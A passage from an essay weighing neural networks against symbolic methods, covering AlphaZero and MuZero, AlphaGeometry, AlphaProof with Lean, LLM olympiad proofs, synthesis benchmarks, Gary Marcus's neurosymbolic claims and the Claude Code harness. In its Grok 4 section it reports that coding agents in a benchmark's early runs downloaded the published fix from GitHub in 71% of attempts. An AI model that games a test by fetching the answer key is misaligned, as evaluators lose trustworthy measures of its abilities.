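where c is a constant and "total tries" counts every move tried from that position. Let c be 1.25, and suppose the search has tried two moves 100 times in all. Move A has been the choice 80 times, with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.6, so its value is 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64. Move B has 20 tries, Q = 0.50 and P = 0.4, which gives 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74. The search therefore looks at B next, although A has the better average, because it has neglected B compared with what the network recommended. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates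 it and the search updates Q for the moves that led there. In the end the program plays one of the moves it has tried most.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained only on games against itself. For each position, the network learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner. This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests, so the network improves by imitating the search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it.

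They then measured how much the search contributed by having AlphaGo Zero's network play without it, always choosing the move to which the network gave the highest probability. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
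| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the new network was nearly as strong as the 2015 program was with it. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program.

AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind removed the parts that relied on features specific to Go, such as the fact that a rotated board is an equivalent position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, which then used a hand-written evaluation function, AlphaZero won 28,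 drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that the match had hampered Stockfish by fixing its time at one minute per move and giving it little memory. In 2018 DeepMind published a longer match on fairer terms, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces all three uses with networks. One turns the board into a vector, a second takes a vector and a move and produces the next vector, and a third predicts the likely winner and the promising moves from a vector. Together they form a latent world model, in which the vector need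 not record where the stones are as long as the networks can use it to predict what the search needs.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. It was trained to predict only five moves ahead, using searches of about a tenth of a second, yet at Go it played as well as the program that was given perfect rules when both searched for ten seconds. This is better than one would expect given that errors build up over long predictions, though a Go search spends much of its time on short lines of play.

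DeepMind had taken the rules out of the search, where they helped to find moves, but still needed them to supply the training signal. During training, an ordinary program ran the real games, listed the legal moves in the actual position and determined the winner.

MuZero also learned 57 Atari games, where search helped less than it did in Go. The program played well when it took the network's preferred move without searching, and extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Search still seems to have mattered during training. When they replaced MuZero's method with one that learns from rewards without searching, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

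In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that played chess at grandmaster strength without searching. All of its training data, about 15 billion move evaluations, came from Stockfish, a program that does search. The method therefore still relied on symbolic search for training, but not for choosing moves during play.

These results fit Sutton's Bitter Lesson well, since later systems dropped human games and hand-written chess knowledge but kept search and learning. Whether they also support the symbolic side depends on what counts as a symbol. Deep Blue searched through positions that a person could read. MuZero's search still treats moves as discrete items and counts how often it has tried each, but the positions in its tree are vectors that people cannot read. An advocate of hybrids can fairly say that the strongest players are networks joined to a search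 program that people wrote, but that program is short and contains nothing about Go.

### AlphaGeometry

Mathematics is useful for this question because researchers have often run the symbolic part by itself. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, which solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. The paper's simplest example is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too.

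1. The system receives the problem in a formal language for geometry.
2. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the known facts and adds every new fact that follows. One rule, for example, is that two triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles. The engine also does the algebra needed for adding up angles and comparing ratios and distances. It stops when it reaches the goal or when nothing new follows, which is what happens here.
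3. A language model reads the problem and proposes one new construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine runs again with the new point. Now BD equals DC, so the triangles ABD and ACD have the same three sides, and the angles at B and C must be equal.
5. If the engine were still stuck, the language model would propose another construction. The loop goes on until the engine finds a proof or reaches a limit. One problem from the 2015 Olympiad took three added points.

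The third step uses the network because the engine's rules only draw conclusions about points already in the figure. The engine also cannot try every point and line that could be added, since there are infinitely many.

Besides finding most of each proof, the engine produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random figures, let the engine deduce what it could about each, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the conclusion did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. This produced 100 million proofs, none of them written by a person, and about 9 million contained constructions.

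Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 onwards, which people had translated into the formal language. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, by Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), later added results for an algebraic method that the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun published in the 1970s:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
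| Engine without algebra | 7 |
| Complete engine | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Wu's method, rerun in 2024 | 15 |
| Wu's method and the engine | 21 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |

For comparison, the average silver medallist solved 22.9 of these problems and the average gold medallist 25.9.

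Wu's method turns a geometric figure into equations. Put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). "AB equals AC" becomes (x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to x = 0. A therefore lies directly above the midpoint of BC, so the angles at B and C are equal by symmetry. On Olympiad problems the equations are far longer, but the procedure is fixed and needs no clever constructions. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten of thirty problems. Sinha and colleagues found that it solved fifteen, fourteen of them in under five seconds each on a laptop, though their software could not express four of the thirty.

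This makes AlphaGeometry's network look less important than it did at first, since the system's lead over the best symbolic rival has shrunk from seven problems to four. The title of Sinha and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their result, because 21 problems is closer to the average bronze medallist's 19.3 than to the silver medallist's 22.9. The network still found constructions that neither older method could replace. A later paper, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), uses heuristics to choose constructions, which suggests that even this step may not need a network in so narrow a subject.

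DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 improves on both parts of AlphaGeometry, with a language model based on Gemini and a faster symbolic engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) also describes a formal language that covers more kinds of problem, such as those in which points move. According to The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2*, the system solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, slightly more than an average gold medallist. That is 84%, up from 54% for the original AlphaGeometry.

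### AlphaProof's training in Lean

A symbolic engine suits geometry because many theorems follow from a short list of rules. Number theory and algebra have no such list, so DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean, a proof checker that accepts or rejects proposed steps but finds none itself.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a game. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals that Lean displays, and each move is a Lean command called a tactic. One example is the theorem that for every number n there is a prime at least as large. The tactic "let p := minFac (n! + 1)" defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. Lean adds p to the known facts, and the program must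 then show that p is prime and at least as large as n. The program loses one point for each tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

AlphaProof chooses its moves much as AlphaZero does. A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search tests the proposals in Lean. At first the network had too few problems to train on, because people had translated relatively few into Lean. Hubert and colleagues had an LLM translate about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from every attempt that Lean accepted.

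Many of the translations were probably wrong, but this did not matter for training because Lean can still check proofs of mistranslated problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was at the silver-medal level. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

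Hubert and colleagues also varied how much computing AlphaProof could use on a problem. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's AI chips raised the share of problems solved by a little over 10 percentage points on two sets of contest problems. Training the network further on variations of each problem added another 15 points, but took hundreds of chip-days per problem. Lean supplied the signal for that training too. As in Go, a better network needed less search. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a search of only 300 steps, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far longer searches.

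### Gold medals in ordinary prose

In July 2025, a year after the silver-medal result, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an LLM had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. They used neither a symbolic engine to find steps nor Lean to check them, so human graders marked the proofs. Google DeepMind switched to an LLM even though it had built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry itself.

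OpenAI also seems not to have used Lean to train its model. A commenter in the Lean community's chat archive wrote that OpenAI had succeeded without a formal environment and, as far as the commenter could tell, with general training methods that did not rely on rewards a computer can verify. OpenAI has published little about that training, so this is an informed guess. The result shows that an AI system can write a long, correct proof without explicit rules of inference. Lean can still be useful for this purpose, since the start-up Harmonic also solved five of that year's problems, with proofs in Lean.

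The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Scientific American, which interviewed two members of OpenAI's team, presented this as progress against made-up answers. The lack of an answer matters because a prose proof can look right and still be wrong, and someone has to read it to find out.

Unlike contest problems, research problems usually lack graders and known solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. The company at first thought its proof of the second problem was probably right but later concluded that it was incorrect.

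### Research proofs that Lean checked

By the summer of 2026, Lean had returned to the process, but only after the proofs had been found. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), with results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean.

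On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, which took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of thinking time each, according to its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of them have a complete proof in Lean. The results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model solved roughly one in eleven. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science results, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Readers can rely on the proofs checked in Lean at once, but have to wait for an expert to go through the rest.

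Lean also checked a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science since 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable can take one of several values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable, following the constraints to all the others, and starting again with another value if that fails. The conjecture states that, with enough possible values per variable, no fast method can tell puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can, unless every problem in the large class called NP has a fast solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of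 their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness". She had to ask Astra what one of the main components achieves, and it answered by combining remarks from all over the paper. The next day, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs were yet understood by any human.

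Advocates of symbols have long argued that explicit knowledge is open to inspection. A Lean proof is fully explicit, and a computer can check every line, but people may learn little from it. The four corridor rules are easy to read because they are short and use familiar terms, not simply because they are symbolic.

A proof checker also verifies only the formal statement it is given. If a translator wrote "odd number" where the original problem had "prime", Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Mistranslation did no harm when AlphaProof was training, but it becomes the main risk when Lean is the final check on a result. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Confirming this takes much less work than reading the proofs, since a statement may take up a page and its proof hundreds.

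Better networks have made the proof checker Lean more useful, because the more mathematics they write, the more there is to check. Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts years, and Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks was still full of errors in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. Networks had competed with symbolic engines at finding proofs, and mostly won, but in this work the networks write the symbolic code and Lean checks it.

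### LLMs against symbolic synthesis tools

Engineers have a comparable choice in program synthesis, where software must find a program that does what they have specified. Symbolic tools have done this for decades by systematic search. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared the best such tool for each of four tasks with GPT-5 and with Qwen, an open LLM with 32 billion weights.

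One task was to build controllers that meet a specification. For example, a controller for a shared printer might have to grant every request eventually and never grant two at once, whatever order the requests arrive in. Other tasks were to write a short function within a given grammar, fill gaps in the protocols that several computers use to coordinate, and complete functions that call themselves.

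| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 | 401 |
| Functions within a grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 | 147 |
| Protocols with gaps | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 | 157 |
| Functions that call themselves | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 | 42 |

The tools ran on ordinary processors and were usually faster. The controller tool took 4.6 seconds on average when it succeeded, while GPT-5 took 107 seconds. GPT-5 did better than the tool on functions within a grammar. It also overtook the protocol tool, solving 149 problems, once Egolf and colleagues stopped requiring its answers to follow the prescribed grammar.

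The program that checked the answers ran out of time on 42 of the tool's controllers and 41 of GPT-5's. The table counts the tool's 42 as solved, because its method guarantees correct answers, but leaves out GPT-5's 41, which might be right or wrong. Even if all 41 were right, GPT-5 would have solved 270 problems, still far fewer than the tool's 396. GPT-5 solved only 150 when it had to write its controllers in the tool's format.

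Egolf and colleagues also limited the LLMs on purpose, to find out what they could do alone. GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, medium reasoning effort and an output cap that it hit on 72 of the controller problems. Qwen could retry until time ran out but got no information about what was wrong with its last answer, and on the protocols fewer than half of its 16,824 replies were distinct. An agent that could run the checker and read its error messages would very likely have done better, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025, several generations behind the strongest models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that search tools were still competitive with a frontier LLM used in the simplest way, but weak evidence about how they compare with the agents of late 2026.

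Anyone relying on the LLMs still needed the checker, because 91 of the 361 controllers that GPT-5 produced in its better format were malformed or broke the specification. The LLMs and the tools also failed on different problems, so running both would have solved 157 of the 171 protocol problems, 17 more than the tool alone.

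## Has the field come round to hybrids?

Systems for games and mathematics still use search programs and proof checkers, even as their neural networks have improved. Gary Marcus goes further, arguing that the makers of general-purpose LLMs have started to build hybrids after years of dismissing them, without admitting it. If he is right, the change should be visible in the systems that companies sell, and perhaps in what researchers believe.

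### Grok 4's exam scores

In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and xAI had built hybrids. Their models, o3 and Grok 4, could write a Python program while answering a question, have an ordinary computer run it, and use the result. Marcus counted this as a hybrid approach because Python is a symbolic system, and he credited it with improving the models' performance.

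One of Marcus's examples is a five-by-five crossword. ChatGPT, apparently working without code, filled the rows with START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS, and listed the fourth word down as REACT, but the fourth column reads RCRCT. A short program that looks up every column in a word list would catch this mistake, and Marcus found that o3 built valid crosswords very quickly when it wrote code.

His main evidence was a graph of xAI's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists the scores of three models in xAI's tests:

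| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 points |
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 points |

Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several agents work on each question, scored 44.4%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

Grok 4 answered about 635 questions correctly without tools and about 330 more with them. But the tools were a Python interpreter and the internet, and xAI did not report separate results for each. Finding an answer on a web page is useful, but it is little evidence of symbolic reasoning. A model with web access may even find the answer key. In early test runs for Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), coding agents could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts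 the software, in 71% of their attempts.

The gains also varied widely. o3 gained less than a third as many points as Grok 4, a difference that access to a symbolic system does not explain. Training may be one reason. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announcement, the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to use its tools, and Grok 4 chooses its own search queries. This contradicts Marcus's statement that companies build in the ability to use code "rather than learning it". People supplied the Python interpreter and connected it to the model, but the network learned when to call it and what to write.

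Marcus also concluded from the graph that extra computing power was bringing smaller and smaller gains to the model without tools. He acknowledged that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, which makes the flattening hard to interpret. xAI described "smooth performance gains" from using more than ten times as much computing power as before.

His argument about training data is stronger. He suspects that companies run symbolic rule systems and train their models on the output, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has acknowledged doing so. xAI reported that it had greatly expanded its "verifiable training data", which had come mainly from mathematics and coding. People or software can check the answers to such questions, and in coding a program usually does so by running tests. Symbolic software can therefore shape a network's abilities, as Lean did for AlphaProof, even when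 the finished model uses no tools.

### Tools before 2025

Critics objected that none of this was new. In August 2021 OpenAI demonstrated Codex, an LLM that turned English instructions into Python, by running the programs it wrote. That October, OpenAI researchers described a network that solved school mathematics problems and used a calculator for the arithmetic. By late 2022 other researchers had built PAL, which Scientific American describes as an LLM that translates a problem into Python, runs the code and puts the answer back into ordinary language. Marcus writes that OpenAI "quietly" began using a code interpreter in 2023, but the company announced it that March.

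One commenter in a Hacker News thread, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, wrote that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. To the commenter, Marcus's essay looked like a surrender, since he was now claiming systems with an LLM at their centre. Another replied that the essay's main point was that leaders of the field had dismissed any need for symbols.

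The second commenter has a point, but the old quotations don't show anyone objecting to calculators. The closest is Hinton's 2018 remark about "people putting programs inside". Marcus describes the code interpreter as exactly what Hinton warned against, and in one sense it is, because people wrote it. But it contains no knowledge of crosswords. The LLM writes the program that checks the columns, and it learned to program from data, so Hinton could cite the same system as support for his view.

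GPT-2 was only a neural network, as Marcus points out, but by 2025 the leading LLMs routinely ran code. This change began around 2021, when general-purpose models first became good enough at programming to make running code worthwhile. The timing suggests that labs adopted tools because better networks could use them. It gives less support to Marcus's account, in which labs turned to tools in "desperation" as scaling ran out.

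### The leaked source code of Claude Code

Marcus found a new example in 2026. On March 31, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by including a debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this was the second such leak in just over a year. The leak did not include the weights of the LLM, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

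On April 11 Marcus called Claude Code "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to Grande AI Hub's *Gary Marcus Calls Claude Code the Biggest AI Advance Since LLMs* (2026). His evidence was a file called print.ts, which contains a single function of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, places where the program chooses between paths. He took it to be the symbolic core of the system. In a post on X, he called Claude Code "the most neurosymbolic thing I have ever seen", with 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

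The file does more ordinary work, including running the agent in a loop, stopping the program when the user interrupts it, and limiting how often it can call the LLM, according to the blog ninetwothree. Its name matches the --print option, which runs Claude Code from a script without the interactive screen. The scripted and interactive modes share a core loop in a different file, query.ts, according to *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* by 0xlumos.

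A simplified version of that loop works as follows:

1. The user types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the program adds it to the conversation.
2. The program collects background information: recent changes to the project, notes saved in memory files, the date and the list of available tools.
3. The LLM reads all this and either answers or asks to use a tool, for example to open a file.
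4. The program checks whether it may run the tool, asks the user to confirm destructive actions, runs it, and adds the output to the conversation.
5. The program calls the LLM again, and the cycle continues until the LLM answers without asking for a tool.

The 486 branches of print.ts are rules in the sense that all software consists of rules. They determine what happens when the user presses a key or the network is busy. None of them is like the corridor's rule about doors, and the LLM has to work out for itself what the user's code does and why the test fails.

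Marcus's source was also an odd choice for a celebration, since Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* presented the same function as a sign of bad engineering at a company whose lead engineer had announced that Claude Code wrote all his contributions to the tool. Readers pointed this out under Marcus's post, and one complained that he seemed to have relied on the article without reading the code. Another wrote that if ordinary software around an LLM counts as neurosymbolic, then ChatGPT's password checks would make it neurosymbolic too. Marcus replied that he had called Claude Code far from perfect and had criticised its engineering in a footnote, and that he saw it as an important step "with many more to go".

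Other parts of Claude Code support his argument better than print.ts does. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes how Claude Code follows a fixed order of work for larger tasks (research, synthesis, implementation and verification) and uses lists to restrict which tools each helper agent can use. People designed these constraints, so the LLM did not have to discover them. OpenAI's Codex originally let the model organise the work but has since added a planning mode and defined roles for helpers. If such structure were useless, the companies would probably be removing it as their models improved.

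*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that Claude Code's documentation describes the product as the harness and the model as what is inside it. So Anthropic is open about the ordinary software around its LLM, although it doesn't call that software "neurosymbolic".

### Replacing the harness

If the half million lines were the great advance, replacing them with something much simpler should make an agent do much worse. Liu and Han tested almost exactly this by running the same LLMs in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source rival, both have special tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic summaries of long conversations. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and does nothing to manage its memory.

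Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to repair real software and ordinary tests determine whether the repair works. They separated the 45 hardest tasks from the rest. On the easier set they obtained these pass rates, taking the first run of each combination:

| LLM | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
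| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Changing the LLM inside Claude Code made a 25-point difference. On the 45 hardest tasks, where one might expect a good harness to matter most, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

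Agents' behavior varies between runs, so Liu and Han also reran the same combinations of model and harness. Repeating a run typically changed the outcome on 13% of the hard tasks, as did switching harnesses. Many published claims about harnesses rest on one run of each and may reflect this noise. The harnesses differed more in cost. The most expensive cost under 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

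Harnesses did matter in some pairings. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind, apparently because it did not continue replies that the model's output limit had cut short. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also cite studies with much larger gaps, including one in which the same model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. But in that study one harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected, so the gap partly reflects how well the researchers connected each harness.

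These results are strong evidence against the idea that Claude Code's hand-written logic explains its success at repairing software, but not against hybrids in general, because mini-SWE-agent's command line lets the LLM run any program on the computer. All three harnesses therefore contain a powerful symbolic system, which Liu and Han never removed. Their tasks are also short compared with a project that lasts for days, where a harness has more to keep track of. On ARC-AGI-3, models did far better with an improved harness, because the standard one discarded most of their memory between moves.

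### What counts as neurosymbolic

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether hybrids have won, because they differ on what counts as one. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote that combining an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, that AlphaGo was neurosymbolic too, and that these are "universally accepted definitions". The replies to Marcus show that they are not universally accepted, but they fit both Kautz's list of types and d'Avila Garcez's usage.

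The alternative is to reserve the word for systems in which people have built in structured knowledge of the subject, such as the geometry rules in AlphaGeometry. The choice of definition changes the answer:

| What makes a system neurosymbolic | Examples | Have the leading labs come round? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software surrounds the network | Every chatbot on sale | They never did anything else |
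| The network uses code or search to do the task | AlphaGo, o3, Claude Code | Yes, but they started years before 2025 |
| People built in knowledge of the subject | AlphaGeometry, the concept learner | Only for specialised tasks |

Under Chollet's definition, Marcus was right about hybrids, but the field changed its mind much less than it seems to have. One of the main deep learning laboratories built AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, when the leaders of deep learning were at their most confident. If AlphaGo was a hybrid, the field was celebrating hybrids during the years when it was supposedly suppressing them.

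The narrower definition is closer to the programme Marcus set out in 2020, which included a large stock of explicit knowledge. By that standard, Claude Code has the hybrid architecture, but most of its knowledge is in the LLM. Marcus conceded something like this in his 2025 essay, writing that the field still lacked good ways to build symbolic world models as an agent goes along. He thought a neurosymbolic foundation was probably necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient.

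d'Avila Garcez, one of the leading researchers on hybrids, does not describe the field as converted either. In his December 2025 article he contrasts neurosymbolic AI with what the big companies were then doing, namely increasing computing power, having models write out their reasoning, and using reinforcement learning to align them. He wants smaller models that reuse explicit knowledge, and an LLM with a Python interpreter is only a small step towards that.

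Connecting a neural network to a symbolic system also does not guarantee good results. In 2023 Marcus and Douglas Lenat had GPT-3 translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day. The translation looked right at first, but it made the date the thing that touches the object. A reasoning program would have drawn valid conclusions from that false statement. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that with output this bad, "you might as well just not have the neurosymbolic system". GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models translate whole mathematical proofs into Lean, so the fault lay largely with the network. Hybrids of this kind became useful when LLMs improved, which supporters of learning can fairly count in their favor.

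### The AAAI survey

Researchers' opinions are harder to measure than their practice. Advocates of hybrids most often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's oldest societies. The survey appeared in March 2025 in a report by 24 senior researchers, including Brooks and Kautz (AAAI, 2025).

Two results attracted attention. Of the respondents, 76% rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Asked to estimate the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning", 61.8% of respondents said 50% or more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented both results as the views of AI researchers in general.

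The first question does not mention neural networks or symbols, although Scientific American's reporter described it as asking whether neural networks alone would be enough. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" included AlphaGeometry and LLMs with code interpreters as well as plain LLMs. Someone who expected a new kind of neural network to succeed would also have answered "unlikely". LeCun, who rejects both LLMs and built-in symbols as the route to human-level AI, would presumably have done so. The 76% is therefore good evidence of doubt about continuing with current approaches, but not of support for hybrids.

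The second question does concern symbols, but it's hard to know what respondents meant by their answers, because nobody has a way to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. Claude Code, for example, is almost entirely symbolic if measured by lines of code but almost entirely neural if measured by computing power, since the LLM does nearly all the arithmetic. The published figures imply that 37% of respondents chose a value between 50% and 75%, most likely exactly half, which is also a natural choice for someone without a firm view. Another 24.8% said at least 75%, and 38.2% said 25% or less.

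Of the same respondents, 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important, but only 23.7% said a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% said it must guarantee correctness. AAAI's panel attributed the low figures to the recent popularity of generative AI and suggested doing more to explain the value of formal methods. It was evidently worried that opinion was moving away from symbols.

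The results also depend on who answered. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The people building the largest models work in companies, so the survey mostly missed them. Only slightly more than 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said reasoning was relevant to their own research. If the 61.8% refers to the group that answered these questions, it represents about 160 people, or a third of all respondents. AAAI also has long-standing ties to research on logic and planning, which probably attracted respondents who favor symbolic methods.

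A single survey can't show a change of mind, but an earlier one gives a rough comparison. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in language processing just before ChatGPT appeared. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field, although respondents had guessed that many more of their colleagues would. About half thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary, but 57% said recent research had brought AGI closer in some significant way.

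The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show a trend. But the earlier one suggests that researchers who believed in scaling alone were already a minority in 2022, and that people overestimated how many there were. This may be because the companies that believed in it were attracting most of the money.

Opinion may also have changed since the AAAI survey, which was conducted before LLMs won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad or wrote proofs of famous conjectures. Some of the 38% who wanted little symbolic machinery would now be more confident in that view. Others may now favor more symbolic machinery after watching LLMs improve with tools. No later survey appears to have settled the matter.

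### Counting papers

Research papers show a clearer upward trend. Colelough found that use of the term "neurosymbolic AI" in academic work began to surge around 2021 and that the surge had not slowed by late 2025. Companies such as IBM publicly support the approach. In 2026, AAAI's conference proceedings included Belle and Marcus's report *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, which argues against relying on scaling alone.

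The number of AI papers of every kind grew quickly over the same years, so a rising count of hybrid papers doesn't necessarily mean that hybrids gained a larger share of the field. Authors also have a reason to apply a fashionable label to work they would have done anyway, and the broad definition includes an LLM with a calculator. Hybrids had become a healthy but still small research area by 2024. A review by Colelough and his colleague William Regli started from about 1,400 papers published between 2020 and 2024, while NeurIPS, the largest conference on neural networks, accepted more than 4,000 in 2024 alone.

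### LeCun and Logical Intelligence

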